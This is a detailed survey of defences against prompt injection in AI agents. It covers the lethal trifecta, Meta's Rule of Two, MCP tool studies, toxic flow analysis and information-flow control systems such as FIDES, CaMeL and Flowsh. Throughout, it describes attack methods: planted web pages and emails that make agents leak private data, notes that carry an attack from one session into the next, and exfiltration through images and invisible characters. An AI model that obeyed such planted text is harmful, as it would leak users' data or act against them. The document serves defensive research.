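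Willison lists 17 cases since April 2023 of researchers reporting this kind of attack, in products such as ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which an attacker could send data out. When a user connects tools from several suppliers, nobody can do this for them, because each supplier controls only its own part. Willison's main complaint about MCP is that it encourages people to mix tools in this way.

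The attack through GitHub's MCP server showed that one supplier can also provide the whole trifecta. A user who checked the agent's connections would have found only one service, from a well-known company.

The trifecta covers only data theft. The agent that sent a false resignation letter to its user's chief executive, for example, did harm without leaking anything. Willison (2025) acknowledges this gap in *New prompt injection papers* and credits Meta with filling it.

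### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a similar rule that Google's Chrome team uses for code that handles untrustworthy input. It considers three properties of an agent:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the model, for example by overwriting a file or booking a flight. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in a session. If a task needs all three and can't continue in a new session with a fresh context, the agent needs supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

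Meta explains the rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which summarises new mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. A spam message contains planted text that makes Email-Bot collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The developer can prevent this by removing any one of the three properties:

- Email-Bot reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends.
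- Email-Bot has no sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment.
- Email-Bot sends messages only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

Some of these options are more practical than others. An assistant without access to the user's real inbox is of little use outside a test. Limiting the senders still leaves the assistant open to attack if an attacker takes over a friend's account or a friend forwards a stranger's message. Restricting what the assistant sends preserves most of its usefulness, although images and links in a permitted message can still leak data, as they did in Copilot Cowork.

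Meta applies the rule to three other hypothetical agents. One is a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's personal details, so Meta restricts its actions. A person must confirm every booking or payment, and the assistant opens only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it has constructed itself.

A research assistant must be able to fill in forms and visit any site, so Meta restricts its access to private data instead. Its browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins, and the assistant gets little information about the user beyond the request. Meta also wants the user to know how the assistant might share that information.

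The third agent writes and runs code across a company's internal systems, including some production systems. Its developers want it to work quickly without asking for approval, so they restrict what it reads. A filter blocks data written by untrusted authors, and a person can release anything blocked by mistake.

Meta says that following the rule reduces the severity of attacks "deterministically", meaning the reduction doesn't depend on how the model responds to planted text. That is true only if the restrictions themselves work. None of the three designs removes a property completely. The travel assistant can still open web pages, and Radware showed that an agent can spell out private data by choosing which of the addresses it has received to open. The coding agent is safe from planted text only if its filter correctly identifies every author, including whoever wrote any outside software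 the agent reads.

### The eight combinations

An agent can have any of eight combinations of the three properties. The table gives the worst likely outcome of each combination, assuming that a missing property is completely absent.

| Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Can change state or communicate | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The agent gives a wrong answer |
| Yes | No | No | An attacker puts a falsehood in the answer, and the user acts on it |
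| No | Yes | No | The agent gives a wrong answer about private records |
| No | No | Yes | The agent makes a mess of a test environment by mistake |
| Yes | Yes | No | An attacker distorts what the user learns about their own records |
| Yes | No | Yes | An attacker uses the agent to send spam or damage unimportant systems |
| No | Yes | Yes | The agent destroys or publishes sensitive data by mistake |
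| Yes | Yes | Yes | An attacker steals private data or controls sensitive systems |

Meta's rule requires supervision only in the last case. In the four cases without untrusted input, an attacker can't reach the agent, so any damage comes from the agent's own errors. An error can still do as much damage as an attack if the agent has access to a production database. Meta doesn't intend the rule to cover errors, and recommends it as a supplement to ordinary precautions such as giving an agent no more rights than it needs.

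### Harm without private data

Meta's original diagram labeled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected to this label for an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state, because an attacker could use such an agent to do harm even if it had no access to private data. He also pointed out that an exception for this pair would complicate the rule.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access includes access to any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without sensitive access, such as one in a tight sandbox, can freely write to and communicate with systems that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label on the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk". One of the rule's authors explained on the forum Hacker News that the rule is a minimum requirement for preventing the most serious effects of prompt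 injection and doesn't guarantee sufficient security.

The reply makes the rule consistent, but largely by definition. If an attacker could do serious harm through a system, that system counts as sensitive, so the agent has all three properties. The developer still has to work out which systems are sensitive, which can be hard. A developer could reasonably have thought that Cline's bug-sorting agent had no access to anything important, because its route to the publishing keys ran through a shared cache.

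The reply also considers only harm to the agent's user. An agent in this configuration could send spam to thousands of strangers without affecting the user's security. Meta lists spam among the problems that the rule doesn't address.

In a commentary also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the blogger behind the security blog mbgsec guesses that changing state doesn't include changes to the agent's own memory, but thinks it should for agents that keep notes between sessions. This matters because Radware's attack on ChatGPT stored the attacker's rules in the agent's memory.

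If saving a note doesn't count as changing state, an attack could span two sessions that each comply with the rule. In the first session, the agent reads a planted email along with private mail and saves the attacker's instructions as a note. In the second, it reads no mail from strangers and is allowed to send messages, but it loads the note and follows the instructions. To prevent this, the host has to treat notes from any session that read untrusted content as untrusted input in every later session.

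### Switching between configurations

An agent can change which two properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, an agent begins with access to the internet but not to internal systems. The host then makes a one-way switch, turning off the agent's ability to communicate before giving it access to internal data. Meta leaves most of the details to developers, but its principle is that no switch should let an attack complete the full chain from untrusted input, through sensitive access, to a change or a message.

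The order matters because planted text stays in the context even if the host then blocks further browsing, and private data stays there after the host closes the database it came from. But the host can withdraw a tool for sending messages at any point, which stops the agent from sending anything more. Once a session has read both untrusted content and private data, it can therefore comply with the rule only if the host removes the agent's ability to change state or communicate, and the host can't safely restore that ability later in the session.

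*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) supports this kind of switch with a mathematical proof. The paper assumes that the attacker chooses which untrusted content the model treats as an instruction and when the model obeys it, so the result doesn't depend on how well any particular model resists prompt injection. In one case study, an agent with a payment tool meets the paper's definition of security again if the host withdraws that tool the first time the agent reads untrusted content.

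Another case study concerns leaks through images, like the EchoLeak attack on Copilot. The paper compares two runs in which the agent reads the same email but has different private data. If the runs request different images, anyone who sees the requests can learn something about the data. Blocking images from the first untrusted read onwards solves the problem, but a list of permitted sites doesn't. The switch therefore has to cover every outbound channel, not only the agent's own tools.

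This protection can make an agent less useful. Email-Bot would lose its ability to send mail as soon as it opened a message from a stranger, which might happen at the start of each day. The developer could have it send any planned messages before it reads new ones, or start a new session to send them. But a reply to a stranger has to draw on the stranger's message, and passing the message itself into the new session would also pass in any planted text.

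### Most agents have all three

One objection to the rule is that useful agents tend to need all three properties. People want an assistant that reads incoming mail, knows their calendar and replies to invitations. A coding agent usually has to read other people's code, use the company's own code and install software from the internet. Meta accepts that some popular uses will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background agents, for which asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

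Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) give the best available figure in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, a report from the security company Adversa AI and outside contributors. They assessed 100 agents that businesses use, in ten classes such as coding, browser and customer-service agents, and found the lethal trifecta in 98 of them. The two exceptions were a general assistant and a data engineering agent.

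The researchers chose the 100 agents to cover each class and include its leading vendors, so the agents are not a random sample. They assessed each agent's default settings from documents and other public evidence and didn't attack the agents. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* counts an agent as having external communication if it has any default channel for sending data outside the operator's control. It scores approval requirements separately, so an agent that asks a person before sending each message would apparently still count. Fewer than 98 of the agents therefore probably break Meta's rule. The main report also describes the third property more loosely, as the ability to execute tools, which could include tools that never send anything out.

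Adversa AI's scoring method combines this view with an assessment of individual features. It rates an agent on ten features that an attacker might exploit, such as its memory and the outside data it reads. Each gets a score *s* from 0 to 5 and a weight *w*, and the weights add up to 1. The formula for the agent's exposure is:

A = max(1, 10 × Σ(*w* × *s*) / 5)

An agent with the lethal trifecta gets an exposure score of at least 4.8 out of 10, whatever the formula gives. Without this minimum, an agent with few features could score low even if those features were enough for an attacker to steal data. However, 98 of the 100 agents qualify for the minimum, so it does little to help a buyer choose between them.

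A critic could take this figure to mean that the rule is too strict to be useful, since almost every product would break it. A supporter could reply that most products are dangerous, and that developers can at least use the rule to see where to add restrictions. Neelou and colleagues take the supporter's position. They don't expect anyone to stop untrusted input reliably, so they advise companies to concentrate on the other two properties by giving the agent a separate identity with minimal rights for each task and by inspecting outgoing traffic.

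### A census of MCP tools

Neelou and colleagues looked at finished products, but users can also assemble the trifecta from separate tools. To find out how easily, Zhao and colleagues collected 1,360 MCP servers from two public directories and a list on GitHub. The servers offered 12,230 tools in total.

A language model classified each tool by whether it could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out, based on the name, description and required inputs of that tool and of the others on the same server. Three reviewers then checked the classifications and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage flagged 5,666 tools as potentially risky.

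A description shows only what a tool is supposed to do, so the researchers also ran the tools in the code editor Cursor. For each suspected capability, they wrote a request that told the agent which tool to use, and a program typed the requests into Cursor and saved the conversations. Where possible, they planted their own outside text and fake secrets to see whether a tool had fetched, read or sent them. A language model judged the records, and three reviewers checked its judgements. This confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7 percent of the total.

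| Capability | Confirmed tools | Tools with only this capability |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in outside text | 487 | 472 |
| Read private data | 406 | 391 |
| Send data out | 190 | 180 |

Another 17 tools had two of the capabilities, and two tools had all three. One of those two runs commands, so an attacker could use it to download a web page with planted text, read a file of keys and upload the contents.

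The count of 1,062 confirmed tools is probably too low. About 30 percent of the servers required accounts that were hard to get, some needed complicated software, and several didn't run reliably. A flagged tool that the researchers couldn't confirm may therefore be harmless, or it may have been impossible to test.

In the first stage, the language model found 98.0 percent of the tools that the reviewers considered risky, and 85.5 percent of its positive answers were correct. In the second stage, these figures rose to 98.8 and 95.1 percent. They may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because the reviewers saw its reasoning before giving their own answers.

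Confirmed tools appeared on 370 servers, or 27 percent, but only two servers offered all three capabilities. Most users would therefore create the dangerous combination by connecting several servers. This is easy to do by accident, because different kinds of server tend to supply different parts of it. Tools that send data out were most common on email and communication servers, tools that read private data were most common on software development servers, and tools that bring in outside text were most common on social media servers. There are about 37.6 million ways to pick one confirmed tool for each capability.

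### Attacks across randomly matched tools

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether such combinations work in practice. They chose ten tools for each capability, favouring popular ones, and arranged them into ten chains. Nine chains randomly combined tools from different servers, and the tenth used three tools from one Microsoft 365 server. Cursor ran each chain ten times with its default model and no approval requests. In a typical test, the user asked the agent to fetch a web page. The page contained planted instructions to read private data with the second tool and send it out with the third.

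The researchers tried each of the ten chains ten times, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. Nine chains leaked data to them at least once, but a single leak was enough for a chain to count as successful, so that result makes the attacks sound more reliable than they were. The most successful chain, which fetched a web page, read a file and sent an email, worked eight times. The Microsoft 365 chain, which read a planted email and then sent older messages to the attacker, worked three times.

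The chain that never worked combined a web page reader, a work-planning board and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. The researchers suggest that an attacker is less likely to lead a model through tools that have little to do with each other. A rule that only counts properties would treat this chain the same as the one that worked eight times. The rule would still be right to treat the chain as possible, because a more persuasive attacker or a more compliant model might complete it.

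The experiment supports the view that risk depends on the combination of tools, because developers who had never coordinated had supplied all the parts of a working attack. But the census doesn't show how many people have installed such tools together. The researchers' tests of other models showed that the choice of model also matters.

### Searching for toxic flows

Someone who connects several servers may have dozens of tools and no clear idea of what they can do together. In July 2025 Invariant Labs (2025), by then the research division of the security company Snyk, introduced toxic flow analysis, a method for finding dangerous combinations before an attacker does. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a toxic flow as a sequence of actions that leads from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to a way to send that data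 out.

The analysis starts with a graph of the order in which the agent could use its tools. It adds information about each tool, such as how far to trust its output, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. It then looks for sequences that would break a security rule and scores them. In the attack on GitHub users, such a sequence would be reading public issues, opening a private repository and then creating a public pull request. The method can use both the list of installed tools and records of what agents do while running.

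Invariant Labs argues that a proper analysis has to consider every combination of tools, because an agent may use any of them together. With *n* tools there are 2ⁿ combinations, or more than a million for 20 tools. Checking for the lethal trifecta takes much less work, because it only requires checking, for each of the three ingredients, whether any tool supplies it. The graph is more useful for showing the user which tools form the dangerous sequence, and so which one to remove.

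Invariant Labs released an early version of the method in MCP-scan, a free program that checks the MCP servers on a user's computer. An example from Snyk shows it giving separate warnings for a possible data leak and a possible destructive action, so it looks for more than the lethal trifecta. Snyk's *Agent Scan* describes a program that searches the computer's configuration files for agents, skills and MCP servers, then connects to the servers and reads their tool descriptions. Connecting to a server can be risky because the scan runs whatever commands are in the server's configuration, so the program asks the user before it starts each local server, unless the scan is running in the background.

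The results depend on correct information about each tool. A dishonest or careless description can hide a capability, just as a false MCP hint can. Zhao and colleagues had to run the tools as well as read about them, and even then they could test only some. Invariant Labs' announcement gives no figures for how many toxic flows the method finds or how many of its warnings are false. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks called the method an emerging technique in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) and rated it "Assess", below "Trial" and "Adopt".

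It is also hard to tell from a list of tools whether an agent will encounter untrusted content. A file reader, for example, brings in a stranger's text only if the user has saved a stranger's file. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), a study of skill files, defines ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. One pairs sending data over the network with reading files, and another pairs it with reading credentials. The study's version of the lethal trifecta requires all three capabilities but leaves out untrusted content, which the researchers regard as part of how an attack arrives and test separately.

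Leaving out untrusted content makes the check stricter, because it forbids some combinations even if no attacker could reach the agent. It also makes the trifecta redundant as a separate pattern, since any agent that can read files and credentials and send data already matches both shorter patterns. Most coding agents would match them too.

A user who gets a warning about almost every agent may learn to ignore the warnings. The scores could help by putting the worst flows first, but they can't distinguish legitimate use from an attack that follows the same path. An agent might read a web page, open a private file and email it to the user's accountant, as the user asked. Or it might instead email the file to an address from the web page. Both sequences use the same three tools in the same order, so a search of the tool set gives the same warning for both.

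## The view that risk should be judged by tracing data into each tool call

On this view, the host should judge each tool call separately by checking where every argument, and the decision to make the call, came from. The email to the accountant and the email to the stranger differ only in the recipient. A host that records where each address came from can send the first and stop the second without removing any of the agent's tools. A tool's risk class or a list of the session's tools can't distinguish the two emails, because both are drawn up before either email exists.

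Tracing data also catches attacks that contain no instructions, such as a public post that falsely gives the attacker's address as an event organiser's. A host that traces the address to that post can ask the user before sending anything there.

The origin of the decision to make a tool call also matters. A check on the recipient alone would not have stopped the false resignation letter, because the problem was that a stranger's email had led the agent to write it.

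### Labels for trust and for readers

Information-flow control attaches a label to every piece of data, updates the labels as data moves, and checks them before the data can have an effect. Computer scientists developed it for ordinary programs in the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) applied it to agents.

Each label has two parts. The integrity part marks data as trusted (T), such as the user's request, or untrusted (U), such as a stranger's web page. The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data. For an email, these are usually the sender and the recipients.

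When an agent combines two values, the result takes the stricter version of each part. It is untrusted if either value was untrusted, and only people who may read both values may read it. Mathematicians call this operation a join and write it ⊔:

(T, {Ann, Ben, Cara}) ⊔ (U, {Ben, Cara, Dev}) = (U, {Ben, Cara})

A summary of these two documents is therefore untrusted, and only Ben and Cara may receive it.

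Tracking is less precise when data passes through a language model. A host can follow each value through an ordinary program, but any word of a model's output may depend on any part of the context, so the host gives the output the combined label of everything in the context. This overstates the influence of most inputs, but it doesn't miss any.

### A rule for email

Suppose the host sends an email only if the recipient's address comes from trusted data and the recipient may read everything in the body.

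In the conference example, the search results are untrusted and anyone is allowed to read them. The file of keys is trusted, but only the user is allowed to read it. The email fails the first condition because the agent took the address from the planted post, and it fails the second because the attacker is not allowed to read the keys. The host therefore blocks the email, however persuasive the post was.

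Suppose a client emails to ask for a delivery date, and the user tells the agent to reply. Mail servers can confirm that the sender's address is genuine, so the host can treat the address as trusted. The client's message is untrusted, and its permitted readers are the user and the client. The agent takes the date from a schedule that the user, a colleague and the client may all read. The body of the reply may be read only by people allowed to read both the message and the schedule. The client is one of them, so the host sends the reply. If planted text in the client's message had made the agent add a private salary file, only the user would have been allowed to read the reply, and the host would have blocked it.

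The rule is too strict for the email to the accountant if the label on the private file names only the user as a reader. The host would block the email even though the user asked the agent to send the file. Costa and colleagues describe a looser policy called robust declassification, which lets private data go to a new reader as long as only trusted data influenced the call, since the user then presumably intended it.

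But the agent in that example had also read a web page, which makes its whole context untrusted. To benefit from the looser policy, an agent needs a way to use a page without letting the page influence its decisions.

### One model plans and another reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them.

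If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email and the controller stores it in a variable called VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the output in VAR2 and signals to the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then sends the controller a command to display VAR2. Text planted in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the model that chooses the actions.

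The one exception is when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. Willison still called the proposal "pretty bad", because it makes assistants harder to build and worse to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through would undo the protection.

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out that the design protects the choice of tools but leaves their arguments open to attack, a further weakness that Willison (2025) discusses in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. For example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the right steps, but if an attacker has altered the notes, the quarantined model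 may return the attacker's address, and the controller will send the document there.

### Microsoft's FIDES

Costa and colleagues' FIDES system adds labels to the two-model design. Its planner is the model that chooses tool calls. When a tool returns a result, the host compares each field's label with that of the planner's context. The planner sees only the fields that would leave the context's label unchanged. The host stores the other fields in variables and gives the planner their names instead, so the context stays trusted.

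The planner can pass a variable to a tool, and the host fills in the real value with its label just before the call. The planner can also query a quarantined model about the variable, and the answer goes into a new variable with the combined label. As a last resort, the planner can read the variable directly, but its context is then untrusted for the rest of the task.

Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted data alone led to it. The second allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents.

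Suppose the user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of the three latest emails. The planner fetches the emails into a variable, has the quarantined model summarise them, and passes the summary to the messaging tool without reading it. The user named the colleague, and no email influenced the planner's choices, so a policy that permits untrusted message text allows the call.

Other tasks require the planner to learn something from the emails, such as whether any contain a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and record this restriction in the label. A policy may then let the planner act on the answer, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit. The attacker could still get a false meeting added to the calendar.

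Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. It pairs ordinary tasks with planted ones in more than 900 combinations. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo scores an attack by inspecting the simulated accounts afterwards, for example to see whether money has moved.

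With GPT-4o, an agent without defences carried out 152 planted tasks, while FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company labelling its own data wouldn't know in advance which fields an attacker would choose.

The count of zero also depends on how the researchers defined an attack. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with its checks on, but the researchers discounted them after inspection. The cases they discounted across all the agents they tested included Slack messages that the policy allowed because they contained no links and revealed nothing confidential. An attacker who can send such messages in the user's name could still do some harm.

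The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Plain agent, no checks | Plain agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Most of FIDES's failures were intentional. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent. In other cases, GPT-4o confused the variables or read data it didn't need. Using o1, a stronger model, raised the travel score from 41 to 68 percent.

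### Google DeepMind's CaMeL

Before any tool runs, CaMeL's planner writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python, a language that models write well. If the user wants to remind Bob about a meeting and says Bob's address is in the latest email, the program fetches the email, has a quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder there.

A custom interpreter runs the program one step at a time and tracks which values came from which. It tags each value with capabilities, which record the value's sources and permitted readers (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the call and its capabilities and returns a decision with a reason. Bob's address came from an email, so it is untrusted. In Willison's version of the policy, the reminder goes out automatically only if the address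 is already on a trusted list. Otherwise, the user has to approve it.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this approach with a sandbox that permits email, where an attacker can still leak data in a plausible message. CaMeL can stop that message because it checks where the data came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance how information will flow through a program.

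CaMeL and FIDES differ most in how they handle tasks that depend on what the agent finds. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain that CaMeL's plan can't depend on the results of tool calls, whereas a FIDES planner can read a variable's contents and accept the restrictions that follow. If a user asks an assistant to complete today's to-do list, for example, CaMeL would have to write the plan before reading the list. Kolluri and colleagues report that systems of this kind complete up to 30 percent fewer tasks on AgentDojo. But CaMeL's planner never sees the user's emails or files, so the company that runs the planning model doesn't see them either.

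CaMeL also detects a forbidden step only when the agent reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. An agent could spend a long time analysing an alert, then fail at the last step because its plan didn't include getting approval.

The CaMeLoT extension checks the plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of all the routes it could take, labels the data at each point, and searches for a route that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the route to the planner, which can try to repair the plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the map finite, so it may reject some safe plans. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular file, can be checked only once the program runs.

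### The design-patterns principle

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state a principle that covers all these systems. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, its design must make it impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models, so they describe six designs for more limited agents.

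| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees the results | Nothing, because the model doesn't read it |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the contents of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model examines each document and returns a restricted answer | Get its own document misclassified |
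| Dual LLM | A planner handles untrusted text only through variables | Change the text in a variable |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the data | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The host removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the search, but not the wording of the answer |

The third column matters most to someone choosing a pattern. If a user asks for today's schedule to go to their boss, an agent that plans first will read the calendar and send one email to the boss, whatever a planted calendar entry contains. But the entry can still change the content of the email, a limitation that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge for both plan-based patterns. Labels on the data, as in FIDES and CaMeL, can at least keep out anything the boss isn't allowed to read.

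### When everything becomes untrusted

Critics object that taint spreads. An agent that reads widely soon has an untrusted context, and the host must then block each consequential action or ask the user about it. The plain agent with policy checks, for example, completed only a fifth of the Slack tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues reply that the usual comparison is unfair. Researchers score protected agents on what they finish with no human help, and compare them with unprotected agents that nobody stops. In practice, many products ask the user before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count approvals as well as completed tasks:

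TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals ÷ all tasks

Prudentia extends FIDES by giving the planner access to the labels and policies. The planner has to justify opening a variable and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse a text, which makes the text trusted. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals.

The table gives the results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo. The last column counts all the approvals behind the completed tasks.

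| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent that asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Plain agent with flow control | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed about as many tasks with no approvals as the plain agent did with unlimited approvals. This is a strong answer to the objection, at least for AgentDojo's tasks. With GPT-4o, however, Prudentia used roughly four to ten times as much computing per task as a plain agent with flow control.

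A user who endorses an email without noticing planted text gives that text the same authority as their own request. The approval counts don't measure this risk. Ten separate approvals are tedious, but each one gives the user a chance to notice something odd.

### Tracking what a command does

A shell command is harder to check than an email because its text doesn't reveal what it will read or change. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even an agent allowed only to find and move files could be led to put sensitive ones on a public network drive.

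In November 2026, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, published a shell that labels a command by watching it run. Each command runs in a sandbox. A monitor in the operating system records every file it opens, and all its network traffic goes through a proxy, a program that can inspect and block requests. The command starts with the label of the agent's context and picks up more restrictions as it runs:

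command's label = context ⊔ files opened ⊔ sites contacted

Flowsh keeps the command's changes to files in a temporary layer until the command ends. It then checks the final label against the rules for each file. For example, a command that has read untrusted data might be allowed to write in the project folder but not to change the scripts that git runs automatically. If a change breaks a rule, the user accepts or rejects all the command's changes together. Flowsh cannot undo a network request, so the proxy checks each one before sending it. If the proxy blocks a request, the agent can ask the user for permission to try again.

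The labels stay with the files after the session ends. If an agent saves planted instructions as a note, the note is still labeled untrusted when another session opens it, so an attacker can't get around Meta's Rule of Two by splitting the attack across two sessions. *SPA* (2026) also applies flow control to agents that persist from one request to the next.

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and software tasks, each run three times, and against 19 attacks. Once planted text reached the model, they let the attacker dictate everything the model produced, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists injection. In the runs with approvals, a simulated user always made the right decision.

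| Defence | Completed with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Completed without approvals | Attacks that succeeded without approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Flow control that can't see inside the shell | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

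On Terminal-Bench, a separate set of 89 command-line tasks, Flowsh reduced approvals from 9.7 to 0.4 per completed task compared with the sandbox that allows everything. The share of completed runs fell from 77.5 to 67.8 percent.

The losses on the office and software tasks were concentrated in runs that involved both untrusted and confidential data. Without approvals, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that used untrusted but public data, but only 6 of the 27 that involved both untrusted and confidential data. Approvals raised this last figure to 21. Flow control therefore removes much of the burden from safe work, but tasks that combine untrusted text with private data still often need a person's approval.

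Flowsh is also imprecise. It treats a file as read if a command merely opens it, and it gives all of a command's output the same label. Each shell call took between 0.4 and 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the permissive sandbox, and whole tasks took 17 to 34 percent longer. Flowsh ends every process when its command finishes, so it can't run a server in the background, which developers often need for testing.

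### Someone has to write the labels

The Google DeepMind researchers concede that CaMeL depends on users to write and update security policies. Willison is wary of relying on ordinary users to do this, because he finds such rules difficult even after two decades of work in application security.

Kolluri and colleagues reply that two general policies, one for consequential actions and one for outgoing data, are enough in most practical situations. A developer only has to say which tools take consequential actions and which send data out. Hosts can also work out many labels automatically, such as an email's readers from its address fields.

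Labels that are easy to assign can still be wrong. An email may have more readers than its address fields show. Flowsh gives each website a single label, so a company's own code on GitHub gets the same label as a stranger's bug report. For Terminal-Bench, Kim and colleagues marked package registries as trusted, although anyone can publish a package. The altered version of Cline reached developers through npm, so Flowsh would have treated it as trusted under that setting.

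Costa and colleagues suggest that a system could also relabel an untrusted document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier. FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia also depend on the tools and their descriptions being trustworthy, which a user who installs an unknown MCP server can't take for granted.

Even a correct label shows only where a value came from. An event's real organiser and an attacker may both publish an address in a public post, and the host would give both addresses the same label. The host has to ask the user in both cases, and the user may not know which address is real.

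### Text that misleads the user

Labels also do little to protect a user from believing a false summary. Costa and colleagues treat the agent's replies to its user as harmless by default, so planted text can change a summary without breaking any policy. A stricter policy could require every argument to contain only trusted data. This would stop altered text from going to other people, but it would also stop the agent from forwarding a summary of any stranger's email.

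An attacker can even use a summary to get data out. Willison imagines planted text that makes the quarantined model encode private data as a string that looks meaningless and invite the user to paste it into a website in return for a funny picture. The user, not the agent, sends the data, so the host has no tool call to check.

Flow control works better when the agent itself sends the hidden data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that planted text could make an agent hide secrets in a draft reply using invisible characters, which even a careful user might miss. A confidentiality label would still apply to the draft, because the label depends on what the model has read rather than how the text looks. But a host that also refused to show its own user anything untrusted couldn't summarise a stranger's email.

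## The view that model resistance and human approval can carry part of the risk

Flow control keeps agents from finishing some legitimate tasks. Many developers would rather keep the tools and reduce the danger by choosing a model that rarely follows planted text and having a person check its riskiest actions.

### Likelihood times damage

This view treats prompt injection like other business risks, as the likelihood of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose an agent reads *n* planted texts and follows each with probability *p*. A person stops a share *a* of the resulting actions, and each of the others costs *D*. The expected loss is:

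L = n × p × (1 − a) × D

Suppose a support agent reads 1,000 planted messages in a year and follows 1 percent of them, issuing ten improper refunds. A supervisor catches half, and the host limits each refund to $50. The expected loss is $250, which is too small to justify giving up the agent. If each hijacked action instead exposed customer records and cost $1 million, the same rates would give an expected loss of $5 million.

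OpenAI similarly compares AI agents to human customer service staff. Companies let staff issue refunds even though some customers lie or make threats, and fixed limits in the software keep the losses small. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person, but adds that such a model won't always be feasible or worth the cost.

OpenAI reports that most of the attacks on ChatGPT it knows of try to send secrets from a conversation to a third party, and that most of these fail because safety training makes the agent refuse. This is encouraging, but OpenAI can't count thefts that nobody noticed.

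### Rates for coding, browsing and tool use

An attack success rate is the share of test attempts that make the agent carry out the attacker's task. Recent models have much lower rates than their predecessors. Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, made its largest gains in agent safety in resisting prompt injection. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios.

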